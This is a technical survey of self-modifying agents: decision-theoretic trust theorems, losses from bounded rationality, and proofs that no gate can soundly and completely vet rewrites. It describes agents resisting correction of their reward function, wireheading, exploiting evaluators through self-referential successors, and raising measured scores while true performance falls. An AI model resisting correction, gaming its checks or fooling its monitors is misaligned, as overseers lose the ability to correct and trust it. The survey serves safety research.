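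A program that would rewrite itself to refuse payment is safe, because the researcher will predict the refusal and not send the virus. But a causal decision theorist treats the prediction as something it can't affect. If the researcher has predicted that it will pay, the virus is coming, and paying $100 million is better than losing $150 million. It might therefore pay up to $49 million to avoid a rewrite that would have protected it.

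Judging every choice from one fixed date does not fix this by itself. A causal decision theorist that chose a whole policy before making any observation would still pay the retro-blackmailer, because it would treat the prediction as independent of its choice. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the agent also has to recognise that a program and an accurate prediction of that program give the same answer. UDT judges every choice from one fixed date and also recognises this link between program and prediction.

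### Two versions of updateless decision theory

UDT has two versions, and they differ in how much the agent decides at once. Wei Dai's original version, from *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), is now called UDT 1.0. On observing o, the agent picks the action a that maximises

E(u | I respond to o with a),

where u is utility and E is the expected value according to the prior. UDT 1.1, which Dai proposed the following year, picks the policy π that maximises

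E(u | my policy is π)

and then does whatever π prescribes for o.

*Understanding Trust* (2025), by Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, distinguishes the two with an example. An agent has to press a red or a green button. Someone then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks it to press again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise.

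UDT 1.1 compares the four possible policies and picks green both times. UDT 1.0 considers one press at a time and has to guess the other. Suppose it assigns probability q to the other press being green, whatever it presses now. Green is then worth $10q and red is worth $5(1 − q), so it presses red if q is below 1/3. If q is 0.2, red is worth $4 and green $2. The agent reasons the same way both times, so it presses red twice and gets $5.

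Suppose this agent has a third option at the first press: pressing green and rewiring itself to press green the second time. This option is worth $10, so the agent wants to rewrite itself. For an agent that uses UDT 1.1, the same option is worth only as much as pressing green twice without rewiring.

### What counts as a rewrite

To turn this comparison into a theorem, Demski and his co-authors classify some actions as self-modifying. Each of these actions forces the agent to give particular responses to particular observations. Each also has a counterpart that looks identical from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. For example, a robot that can rewire itself with a soldering iron can also make the same movements without altering anything.

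These twins let us remove the rewrites from any policy without changing its outward behaviour. Take the policy "the first time, press green and rewire myself to press green later; the second time, press red". We replace the rewiring with pretended rewiring and change the second response to green, since the rewired agent would have pressed green. If the new responses include further rewrites, we repeat the process until none are left. We call the result the effective policy.

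The process of removing rewrites has to end, and it must give the same result in any order. Demski and his co-authors ensure this by restricting the available actions. For instance, an agent cannot alter its past actions, and two rewrites cannot keep undoing each other. They also assume that every rewrite always works. A later paper by Demski, *Communication & Trust*, drops the special class of self-modifying actions and gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. He calls this "an incremental improvement" in his *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026).

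On this account, an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that later self given the chance. The theorems show that an agent does not strictly prefer any rewrite. It may still be indifferent between rewriting itself and not, so it also needs a habit of leaving itself unchanged in those cases.

### The easy theorem

If someone fined every program that kept its original code, every program would have a reason to rewrite itself. Demski and his co-authors therefore assume policy fairness, which means that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. With this assumption, the proof of the theorem for UDT 1.1 takes only a few lines.

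1. Take any policy π that includes a rewrite, and let eff(π) be its effective policy.
2. Since eff(π) contains no rewrites, its own effective policy is itself.
3. So π and eff(π) have the same effective policy, and by fairness they have the same expected utility.
4. For every policy with a rewrite, then, some policy without one is just as good.

The fairness assumption excludes differences in computation as well as malicious fines. People mostly rewrite programs to make them run faster or use fewer resources, but a policy specifies only what an agent does, not how much computation it needs to decide. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a Gödel machine that rewrites its proof searcher to make it faster.

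The theorem also evaluates everything by the agent's prior, so it does not show that the agent is well designed. Cole Wyeth makes this objection in *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*. He accepts that a sufficiently powerful agent would, if it could, make itself updateless about its future decisions. But designers know many things about the world that their agent's prior leaves uncertain. An agent that was updateless from the start would keep making sacrifices for worlds its designers know do not exist, whatever evidence it saw. Wyeth would rather build agents that keep updating at least until they know as much as we do. Designers could prevent these agents from rewriting themselves until then, or give them a prior that makes them wary of doing so.

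Wyeth's objection is an argument against using the theorem as a reason to build UDT agents, but it does not solve the problem of trust. Demski and his co-authors want safeguards that a system has no incentive to remove, even when its designers think they have made self-modification impossible, because the designers may be wrong.

Their own objection to the theorem is that UDT 1.1 chooses every response in one enormous calculation, so no earlier agent ever has to trust a later one. A real agent has to do new work in new situations, and its earlier self cannot do all of that work in advance. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had required an agent to approve a successor without predicting its choices, but in UDT 1.1 those choices are already fixed.

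### Trusting a choice before making it

UDT 1.0 is a better test because it chooses each response separately, without knowing the others. It will have a reason to rewrite itself unless it avoids traps like the one with the buttons. The quickest way to ensure that it avoids them is to assume that whenever a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent also judges each of that policy's responses, taken singly, to be at least as good as its own. If the agent's policy included a rewrite, the effective policy would be equally good overall. The agent would then judge the effective policy's response, which omits the rewrite, to be at least as good too, so it would have no reason to prefer the rewrite.

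That proves a theorem, but Demski and his co-authors dismiss it as resting on "a bold and unjustifiable assumption". The theorem assumes that the agent trusts its own decisions. In their main result, Theorem 3, they try to derive that trust from the agent's knowledge of how it decides. Theorem 3 has five assumptions.

- **Limited self-modification.** Each rewrite changes exactly one response, to some other observation, and the new response is not itself a rewrite.
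- **Fine-grained fairness.** Making a rewrite is worth exactly as much as pretending to make it, on the supposition that the agent would give the forced response anyway.
- **Faith in joint argmax.** Consider every pair of a present response and a later response. If the agent supposes only that its later response will be "whichever one belongs to the best pair", it expects to do at least as well as the best pair does.
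- **Action coordination.** The agent is certain that the later response that scores best on its own is also the one that belongs to the best pair.
- **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know what UDT 1.0 will recommend.

Let r be a rewrite that forces the later response b, and let r′ be the act of pretending to make r. Let E(x) be the expected utility of responding now with x, and let E(x, y) be the expected utility of x supposing that the later response is y. J is the description "whichever later response belongs to the best pair", and S is "whichever later response scores best on its own". In each maximum below, x ranges over present responses that are not rewrites.

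1. E(r) = E(r′, b), by fine-grained fairness.
2. E(r′, b) ≤ max E(x, b), since r′ is one of the possible values of x.
3. max E(x, b) ≤ max E(x, y), the value of the best pair, since b is one of the possible values of y.
4. max E(x, y) ≤ max E(x, J), by faith in joint argmax.
5. max E(x, J) = max E(x, S), by action coordination.
6. max E(x, S) = max E(x), because the agent already knows that its later response will be S, so supposing it adds nothing.

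So E(r) is at most max E(x), and the agent does not strictly prefer the rewrite. Unlike the theorem for UDT 1.1, this one does not require the agent to know its later response, only how it will choose that response.

The difficulty is in step 4, where the later response changes from a definite action, such as pressing green, to only a description. The agent then has to value that description as highly as the best definite action.

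Suppose the agent in the button example meets all the other assumptions but has not finished comparing the pairs. It gives a probability of 0.8 to the later half of the best pair being green. On the supposition that its later self will follow the best pair, pressing green now is worth 0.8 × $10 = $8, while rewiring itself to press green later is worth $10. Step 4 fails by $2, so the agent wants to rewrite itself, even though its later self would press green anyway.

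An agent with two buttons could finish comparing them, but a chess position may offer forty moves that each need a long analysis. Demski and his co-authors compare their assumption to knowing how good your next move will be before you know which move it is. They admit that this comes close to breaking their own requirement that an agent should not have to predict its successor. Their agent must either know exactly how much the choice will be worth or overestimate it, though it does not have to predict the choice itself.

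The last clause matters because an agent that wildly overrates its future decisions easily satisfies step 4. It will then turn down rewrites that would have improved it.

Action coordination excludes the agent that guesses its other press will probably be red, because red then scores best on its own while green belongs to the best pair. An earlier version of the theorem, in the paper's appendix, instead assumes that learning one response never changes which other response is best. No prior can meet that condition in the button problem, where the best second press always matches the first. The main version improves on this by allowing the problem as long as the agent leans towards green.

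### What the 2025 theorem leaves open

Demski and his co-authors call their results mathematical sketches and acknowledge gaps in them. The limit of one changed response per rewrite is severe, because replacing a rule of choice or a rule of inference changes the agent's responses to nearly everything. They expect to relax the limit a good deal, but not to remove it for agents that learn. The consequences of a permanent change never end, so an agent can never finish observing whether the change was good.

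A second gap is that the proof assumes, without showing, that the agent can have exact beliefs about its own expected utilities. The descriptions J and S refer to the result of a calculation that uses the agent's own current probabilities, and such exact self-knowledge leads to contradictions like the probabilistic liar. Demski and his co-authors suggest rebuilding the theorem on the 2013 construction that gives an agent a margin of error in its beliefs about itself, but no program can compute that construction's probabilities.

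Both versions of UDT need a list of observations, but an agent that learns by thinking doesn't have one. Demski and his co-authors show why this matters with a variant of counterfactual mugging. The predictor's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand, and the agent watches some practice tosses before the real one. If there are twenty practice tosses and all land heads, the probability that the real toss lands heads is 21/22, or about 0.95.

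Whether the agent should use this figure depends on the predictor. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those twenty heads, UDT 1.1 uses the figure and refuses to pay, since 0.95 is above the threshold of 10/11. If the reward after tails depends on how often the agent would pay across all the sequences of practice tosses it might have seen, UDT 1.1 pays regardless. The agent uses the evidence exactly when the predictor does, which seems sensible.

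Demski and his co-authors would like an agent to treat the results of its calculations in the same way, so that poor early beliefs do little harm. But the example works because we can list the sequences of tosses the agent might have seen. The nearest equivalent for calculations is Eisenstat's Bayesian logical induction, and they only conjecture that adding more constraints on belief to it would give a more realistic theorem.

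### Replacing exact knowledge with shrinking errors

An unsigned web draft from 2026, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to close the gap at step 4 by letting the agent learn. It first supposes that the agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε. The rewrite can then look at most ε better than the best ordinary response, because the remaining steps are equalities and cannot magnify the error. In the button example, the error is $2 and the rewrite looks $2 better. The draft shows that errors in action coordination and in the agent's knowledge of its procedure also only add to this bound. This part of the argument is sound and makes the 2025 theorem much less sensitive to small errors.

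The draft then uses boundedly rational inductive agents to show that the errors shrink. In each round the agent picks a pair of responses, and each pair has a fixed average reward. For every pair, one hypothesis recommends it and promises slightly less than that average. The agent's average reward therefore rises to that of the best pair, just as such an agent learns to take the $10 bill.

This follows from the theory of such agents. But a tiling theorem compares the option an agent takes with rewrites it does not take, and the theory gives no estimates for those rewrites. To fill this gap, the draft requires estimates to match average rewards over the rounds in which the agent makes a given pair of responses, but this does not constrain the estimates if the agent never makes that pair.

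A problem like the one with the cosmic ray also affects the lemma on which most of the later theorems depend. The draft has to show that, for every ordinary response, mistakes become rare even given that the agent makes that response. The proof divides by the response's limiting probability, but an agent that settles on one response gives all the others a limiting probability of zero, as the draft acknowledges elsewhere. Suppose that in round t the agent has a probability of 1/t of making an unusual response, and a probability of 1/t of misjudging which later response is best. Both probabilities approach zero, but if the agent misjudges exactly when it makes the unusual response, the probability of a mistake given that response stays at 1.

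The same lemma also assumes the extra constraints on belief that Demski and his co-authors only conjectured would help. The draft claims that its learning condition is necessary as well as sufficient, which cannot be right as it stands, because an agent that always valued rewrites at zero would never want one, however little it had learned.

Even with the lemma repaired, the first of the draft's main theorems would need the agent's two responses to be independent of each other, and one present response to be best whatever the later one is. The draft gives an example of what happens without independence:

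| Present response | Value if the later response is L | Value if the later response is R |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Y | 0.8 | 0.1 |

X is better in both columns. But if the agent expects to follow X with R and Y with L, then X is worth 0.2 and Y is worth 0.8. The prisoner's dilemma against a copy has the same structure, since defecting is better whatever the copy does but worse overall because the copy makes the same choice. Assuming that there are no such links between choices removes much of the reason for using UDT.

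The draft offers two ways to do without independence. The agent can confine itself to situations where its actual response goes best with every possible later response, but it may then miss the best policy. It can instead explore by trying every pair infinitely often but in a shrinking share of rounds. Exploration is more promising because it deals with the untried pairs and avoids the faulty lemma in the main calculation.

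Exploration causes its own problems in a theorem about trust. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, an earlier try at a similar result, notes that its central inequality can fail for an agent that explores, because such an agent doesn't always take the action with the highest expected utility. The draft responds that the exploratory rounds become too rare to affect the average. But it must also assume that each pair has the same average reward throughout. In Garrabrant's problem with the $100 bonus, taking the $5 pays far more when the agent does it habitually than when it does it to explore. The assumption therefore excludes environments that respond to predictions about the agent, which are the ones that gave an agent using causal decision theory a reason to replace that theory.

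In all these theorems, the successor is the same reasoner with one response changed. It uses the same estimates as its predecessor, and the draft leaves open what happens if the successor uses its own estimates. The draft's guarantee also applies only to the agent's average preference for rewriting itself. If no preference can exceed 1, an agent that wanted to rewrite itself in 1,000 of its first billion rounds would have an average preference of at most one in a million over those rounds. But a single rewrite in any of those 1,000 rounds would be enough to replace the agent, and the theorem would not apply to the resulting agent.

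## How much harm can small errors do once an agent can rewrite itself?

An agent with no reason to rewrite itself might still do so by mistake, and the damage depends partly on how it values its own future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that one kind of perfectly rational agent never does worse by rewriting itself, even with unlimited power to do so. This guarantee weakens quickly if the agent's choices are even slightly imperfect.

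### Three ways to value the future

At each step, the agent in this model picks an act in the world and the policy that will pick its next act. In a second version, it picks its next utility function instead of a policy, and its successor maximises that function. Each step has a value between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies the values of successive steps by 1, γ, γ² and so on, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and adds the results. A future in which every step has a value of 1 therefore has a total value of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9.

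Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns rewards for legal moves and wins. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives every situation the value 1. Whether it types the command depends on how it values the future:

- A hedonistic agent rates each future step by the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent rates the future by its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its acts whatever rewrite it makes.
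- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but takes into account what the rewritten agent would actually do.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and good play earns an average of 0.6 per step. A successor that is satisfied with everything has no reason to play well, so suppose it earns only 0.1.

| Agent | Value of carrying on | Value of typing the command |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
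| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent types the command and, in the worst case, then cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect ratings. The ignorant agent is indifferent to typing it, so it may damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason not to type the command.

Ordinary learning algorithms can differ in a similar way. In a test from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an agent has to reach a gold coin, and drinking a flask of whisky on the way makes most of its later moves random. Q-learning values each move as if the best moves will follow. The best plan after drinking is still to walk straight to the gold, so Q-learning overlooks the harm. Another algorithm, Sarsa, learns from the moves it actually makes, so it learns that drinking leads to poor results.

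### Why the realistic agent does not harm itself

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts does as well, by the original utility function, as the first policy would have done in the same situation. The proof goes one step at a time:

1. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and considers a successor that would act worse than optimally after some possible observation.
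2. The agent gives every possible observation a positive probability, so adopting this successor has a strictly lower expected utility than keeping the first policy.
3. An optimal agent therefore rejects it, and whichever successor it does adopt acts optimally at the next step.
4. The same argument then applies to that successor's choice of successor.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued informally in 2008 that intelligent systems would preserve their goals. Bill Hibbard later proved that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, but others might still modify themselves badly. The 2016 theorem covers all optimal policies, however the agent breaks ties. It also allows harmless changes, such as the agent rewriting its code to run faster.

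The guarantee is limited. A realistic agent with a badly specified utility function will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. It may also rewrite itself to stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers expected utility. And although it won't change its utility function to pretend that it is winning at chess, it might alter the chess program so that the program reports wins.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) illustrates the first problem using an agent that should collect diamonds but starts with a reward function that favours rocks. Walking past a user corrects the mistake. An agent that foresees how the correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user and collects rocks, while one that ignores this effect has no reason to avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds. Ignoring the effect helps in this case, but it also gives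 the agent no reason to protect a good reward function from accidents.

The theorem also assumes that rewriting affects outcomes only through the agent's later acts. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) describe in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* how this assumption can fail when others can see the agent's goals. Suppose an agent promises Alice a reward for treating it well, but will no longer want to give it to her once she has done so. Alice expects this and treats the agent badly. If the agent visibly gives itself a strong dislike of breaking promises, Alice can trust it, and the agent does better even by its old utility function.

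Finally, a realistic agent has to know what each possible successor would do in every situation. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted agents to do without this kind of prediction. Idealised agents can make such predictions because they have unlimited computing power, so we may learn little from them about self-improvement in agents with limited power. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats this as an open question even for the version of AIXI that uses reflective oracles.

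### Four kinds of imperfection

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, keep the realistic agent but drop perfect rationality. They define four imperfections, the first three of which have a maximum size ε:

- **Suboptimal choice.** The agent's choice may have an expected discounted utility up to ε below the best available.
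- **Inaccurate utility.** The agent's utility for a step may differ from the correct utility by up to ε.
- **Inaccurate model.** The agent's probability for any event at the next step may be wrong by up to ε.
- **Wrong discount factor.** The agent uses γ when the correct factor is a larger number γ*, so it cares too little about the future.

For each one, Tětek and colleagues work out how much of the value still attainable at step t the agent may lose. They measure this loss at step t, without discounting it back to step 1. The examples use ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, so the agent can lose at most 10, except in the last row, where γ* is 0.99 and it can lose at most 100.

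| Imperfection | Bound on the loss from step t onwards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal choice | ε/γ^(t−1), up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ) | from 0.01 up to 10 |
| Inaccurate utility | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 |
| Inaccurate model | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 |
| Wrong discount factor | about (2γ*^h − 1)/(1 − γ*), where γ^h = 1/2 | 87 |

The bound for inaccurate utility is easy to reach. Suppose one act is worth 1 and another 0.98, but the agent values both at 0.99. It may take the worse one at every step, losing 0.02 × 10 = 0.2. An inaccurate model can do more damage because its errors compound. If each one-step prediction can be wrong by 0.01, a prediction about the next 20 steps can be wrong by 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 0.18.

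Too much impatience can do even more harm. If an agent uses a discount factor of 0.9 when the correct one is 0.99, it gives the first seven steps slightly more than half the weight of the whole future. It therefore prefers seven perfect steps followed by nothing to seven worthless steps followed by perfect ones forever. Under the correct factor, the first future is worth about 7 and the second about 93.

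Only the bound for suboptimal choice depends on t. An agent with one of the other three imperfections still chooses perfectly according to its own utility function, model and discount factor, so by the theorem about realistic agents, it won't adopt a successor that does worse by those standards. The standards are slightly wrong, but they don't get worse with each rewrite, so the ability to rewrite itself adds nothing to the bound. A constant bound can still be large, as the impatient agent shows.

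### How a tolerated loss grows

Suppose an agent will do worse than it could by δ at step t. Seen from step 1, that loss is worth only γ^(t−1) · δ. A nearly perfect agent, which may fall short by ε at step 1, can therefore accept a plan in which δ is as large as ε/γ^(t−1), a bound that grows with t. A perfect agent is safe from this because its ε is 0, so δ must also be 0 at every later step, however heavily the agent discounts it.

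With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the largest expected losses are as follows.

| Steps ahead | Largest expected loss | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 0.08 | 0.8% |
| 40 | 0.68 | 6.8% |
| 60 | 5.6 | 56% |
| 66 or more | 10 | 100% |

Making the agent ten times more accurate delays total loss by only about 22 steps. Making it more patient helps more. If γ is 0.99 and the agent again tolerates a loss of 0.1% of the maximum, total loss becomes possible only after nearly 700 steps.

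Tětek and colleagues show that the bound is nearly exact with an agent that has two acts, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. At each step, the agent's current policy takes an act and hands over to a new policy. With the numbers above, the first 66 policies take the good act and every later one takes the worthless act. At step 1, this plan is worth 9.99 out of a possible 10, so it is within the tolerated error. At step 67, the rest of the plan is worth 0, so the agent loses everything it could still have gained.

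These losses are averages, and disaster can come much sooner if the agent is unlucky. Suppose a certain first observation has a probability of one in a thousand, and the agent adopts a successor whose mistaken response to it would make every later step worthless. If the observation occurs, the agent loses 9 almost immediately, but the expected loss at step 1 is only 0.009, which is within the agent's tolerance.

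### How far this depends on the worst case

In the model, the agent can adopt any policy that has a name, at any step and with perfect control. Tětek and colleagues chose this as the worst case, but they suspect that an agent in a complex world could achieve almost the same freedom over time with a more limited ability to rewrite itself. The calculation behind the bound does not depend on how much the agent can change, so restricting its rewrites does not by itself improve the guarantee.

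The calculation does not require any rewriting. A fixed program could count its steps, act perfectly 66 times and then stop doing anything useful, with exactly the same losses. Tětek and colleagues get a constant bound for agents that cannot rewrite themselves by assuming they stay within ε of the best choice at every step. This is reasonable for an agent that runs the same search each time. Once the agent can replace the search, its accuracy at step 1 is no longer good evidence of its accuracy at step 67, so we can no longer take the assumption for granted. The comparison does not show that rewriting usually makes agents worse.

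The exponential growth also requires the agent's errors to be coordinated. In the example with 66 good steps, each policy's successor is exactly the one that keeps the plan on schedule. Suppose instead that mistakes are random, and that at each step the agent has about a one in 9,000 chance of adopting a permanently useless successor. Its expected loss at step 1 is also 0.01, but after 66 steps it is only about 0.08, compared with 10 in the worst case. The agent has an even chance of surviving more than 6,000 steps, though it still fails eventually because nothing repairs a useless successor.

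Tětek and colleagues calculate average losses for random errors in utility and in the model. If each utility is too high or too low by ε at random, the expected loss can still be a quarter of the worst case. They have no such result for suboptimal choices, the only imperfection for which the loss grows. They suspect that many realistic models would behave similarly in the long run, but say that this needs checking. They also suggest studying agents whose errors are usually negligible but occasionally large, and agents that know how unreliable they are. Knowing this might make an agent more reluctant to rewrite itself, although in the present model the same errors would affect its reasoning about them.

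Whether this matters depends on why the agent discounts. If its designers really care so little about later steps, they lose at most 0.01 by their own standards. But designers often discount because planning far ahead is too hard to compute, and they will still care about step 67 when it arrives. In a presentation of the same work, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2021) call exponential discounting "the culprit" and ask for alternatives.

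One alternative is to fix the number of steps and weight them all equally. A loss at step 67 then counts in full at step 1, so an agent that tolerates a total loss of 0.01 cannot plan to lose more than that later. But this makes the tolerance much harder to meet, since over a million steps the agent could lose only a hundred-millionth of a point per step on average.

Outside correction might also help, though the model doesn't include it. In the example with 66 good steps, restoring the first policy at step 67 would give another 66 perfect steps. More generally, wherever the first policy is still within ε of the best choice, going back to it loses at most ε and may gain far more. But somebody has to notice the decline first, and *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that checks with a fixed time budget can miss losses that build up from one accepted rewrite to the next.

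## Which guarantees about a rewrite are impossible, and what restores them?

Designers can try to stop an agent's decline by using a gate to check every rewrite before the agent installs it. A gate is a procedure that must halt and either accept or reject a proposed rewrite, such as a proof checker, a set of tests or a program trained to review code. According to University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026), self-improving coding agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine edit their own code, run a set of tests and keep the version that passes more of them. Designers care about the agent's true score, which is how well it really performs, but a gate has to decide using finite computation and data.

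### A program that waits for the verdict

Let p be the present agent and q its proposed successor, both of them programs, and write J(p) for the true score of p. Two properties are desirable in a gate:

- It is sound if it accepts q only when J(q) > J(p).
- It is complete if it accepts q whenever J(q) > J(p).

Moser, Frolov and colleagues prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no gate has both properties, even for a very simple score. Let a program score 1 if it halts and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and let it score 0 otherwise. Let p be a program that just outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0. By Kleene's recursion theorem, some program q can obtain its own code and do the following:

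1. Run the gate on p and q.
2. If the gate accepts q, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects q, output 1.

The gate always halts, so q does too. If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p, so the gate is unsound. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is better than p, so the gate is incomplete.

For example, suppose a gate runs q for a million steps and accepts it only if it has output 1 by then. q starts by running the gate, which runs q, which runs the gate again, and the million steps pass without any output, so the gate rejects q. Without a time limit, q takes slightly more than a million steps to finish running the gate and find that it is rejected. It then outputs 1, which means the gate has rejected a real improvement.

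A designer could patch the gate to accept this particular q. The patched gate would classify q correctly, because q still calls the old gate and still outputs 1. But the patched gate is a new program, and the same construction produces another successor that it misclassifies.

The argument works for any score that depends only on a program's outputs, as long as some program scores higher than another. The successor imitates the worse program if the gate accepts it and the better one if the gate rejects it. The argument covers an agent's expected reward in an environment, but not its speed, because two programs can give the same outputs at different speeds.

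### What goes beyond Rice's theorem

Once p is fixed, "better than p" is a nontrivial property of what a program does, so by Rice's theorem no gate can decide it for every program. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) reach the same conclusion directly from Rice's theorem in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's, but their proof also shows how a successor can make the gate err by using it as a subroutine. They compare this to AI systems that learn to exploit their evaluators.

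Their second theorem is about finding one good rewrite, which looks easier than judging every rewrite and may be all an agent needs. A searcher receives p and the code of a generator, a program that lists proposals. The searcher must halt and return either a proposal from the list or "none found". It is sound if every proposal it returns is an improvement, and weakly complete if it returns a proposal whenever the list contains an improvement. It may skip difficult proposals as long as it finds one that works.

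A generator that defeats a given searcher lists a program q first and then lists p repeatedly. The program q runs the searcher on this same generator and outputs 0 if the searcher returns q and 1 otherwise. If the searcher returns q, then q is no better than p. If it doesn't, then q is the only improvement on the list, and the searcher is wrong whether it returned p or "none found".

The requirement to halt is essential here. A searcher with unlimited time could run all the proposals side by side and return the first one to output 1. It would find an improvement over p whenever one existed, but if none existed, the agent would wait forever.

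Tossing coins does not help a gate either, even though q cannot predict the tosses. Suppose a gate always halts and is right about each pair of programs with probability at least 2/3. If it tosses at most ten coins, there are 1,024 possible sequences of tosses. A deterministic program can run the gate on all of them and accept q if at least half lead to acceptance. That program would be a sound and complete deterministic gate, which is impossible. The same argument applies to any gate that halts on every sequence of tosses, because the number of tosses it can make has an upper limit.

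Letting a gate remember earlier proposals does not help, because the first theorem applies to each state its memory can be in. The theorems assume that the gate is a program, so they do not apply to a gate that consults a person, but they also give no reason to think that the person will judge rewrites correctly.

### How much depends on allowing every proposal

A gate can easily be made sound by rejecting every rewrite, or complete by accepting every rewrite. A more useful sound gate, like the Gödel machine's, accepts a rewrite only with a valid proof that J(q) > J(p). Moser and colleagues show that such a gate must reject infinitely many improvements.

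To see why, let q be a program that always outputs 1. It improves on p exactly when p does not output 1. By going through all possible proofs, we could list every p that the gate would let q replace. If the gate missed no improvements, this would be a complete list of the programs that never output 1. We could also list the programs that do output 1 by running all programs side by side. Every program would eventually appear on one of the two lists, so we could decide whether any given program outputs 1. That is impossible, because it is a form of the halting problem. The gate must in fact miss infinitely many improvements, because if it missed only finitely many, we could add them to the first list by hand. The difficulty in this example is proving how bad the present agent is, since the successor's score is obvious.

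All these results concern the worst case. For every gate there is a proposal that it misjudges, but a particular agent may never make that proposal. Hiding the gate's code would stop a proposer from deliberately building q. This protection weakens over time, though, because the proposer can learn to predict the gate's decisions by observing which proposals it accepts.

A proposer can produce undecidable cases even if it has no information about the gate. Suppose it proposes the successor "run r, then output 1" for every program r. A gate that classified all of these proposals correctly would solve the halting problem. Keeping the proposer and the gate separate therefore prevents deliberate exploitation, but it doesn't make a sound and complete gate possible.

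Restricting the programs that the agent may propose works better. If every rewrite changes one of twenty settings whose effects engineers have already proved, a gate can classify every rewrite correctly. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but add that designers can build models with guaranteed alignment from a finite set of proven operations. An earlier paper had used computability theory to argue that nobody can ensure that a sufficiently complex AI system never acts unsafely. Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that this does not rule out practical work on safety. They are right, since designers can choose which programs to build and never need a gate that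 works for all possible programs. However, the restriction also prevents the agent from making good rewrites that fall outside the permitted set.

### Checking everything within a time limit

Moser and colleagues also prove a positive result that leaves the programs unrestricted but changes the score. A program's measured score is 1 if it outputs 1 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. The searcher considers only the first B proposals and allows the generator a limited number of steps to produce each one. It runs every proposal for T steps and returns the first with a higher measured score than p. This searcher always halts and is sound and weakly complete for the measured score. Moser and colleagues checked this theorem and the two impossibility theorems with Lean, a proof checker.

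The program q from the earlier proof no longer causes a problem, because it has to finish running the searcher before it outputs anything. The searcher may run each proposal for T steps, so running the searcher takes more than T steps. As a result, q runs out of time and gets a measured score of 0.

The limits can differ between agents and grow as agents become more complex, as long as the searcher can compute them before it starts. The result also extends to agents that act in an environment, if the numbers of steps, actions and observations are finite, the agent's computing time per step is limited, and all probabilities and rewards are computable fractions. The searcher can then compute the expected reward by going through every possible history. With ten possible observations at each of 20 steps, there could be 10²⁰ histories, so this is often possible only in principle. If the probabilities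 can be arbitrary computable real numbers, no procedure can always tell whether one expected reward is higher than another. A gate could still accept a rewrite when its estimates are precise enough to prove a gain of some minimum size.

### A rising measured score and a falling true score

These guarantees don't cover the true score, and Moser and colleagues show how far it can diverge from the measured score over a series of rewrites. Suppose there are ten tasks, numbered 0 to 9, and the correct output for each is 1. The true score counts the tasks that the program eventually gets right, while the measured score counts only those it gets right within T steps. The starting program p₀ gets every task right, but always waits T + 1 steps before it answers.

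The program pᵢ, which results from the ith rewrite, handles task x as follows:

- If x is less than i, it outputs 1 immediately.
- If x is at least i but less than 10 − i, it waits T + 1 steps and then outputs 1.
- If x is 10 − i or more, it outputs 0.

| Program | Right within T steps (measured score) | Right but late | Wrong | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| p₁ | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
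| p₂ | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| p₃ | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| p₄ | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| p₅ | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each rewrite speeds up one slow task and ruins another. The gate measures the gain but not the loss, because the ruined task was already too slow to count. It therefore accepts all five rewrites, which together halve the agent's true score. This happens even though the programs never refer to the gate and nobody is trying to manipulate its result. The University of Cambridge post describes the test as a ceiling on how good a self-improving agent can become, but here the test also lets the agent become worse than it was at the start.

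The damage has a limit in this example because every success the gate counts is real, so the true score can never fall below the measured score. The two meet at 5. But an agent could lose more in a single step. If the first rewrite answered one task quickly and got the other nine wrong, the measured score would rise from 0 to 1 while the true score fell from 10 to 1. There is no such limit if the test can count false successes, as it might if an agent altered the file that records its results.

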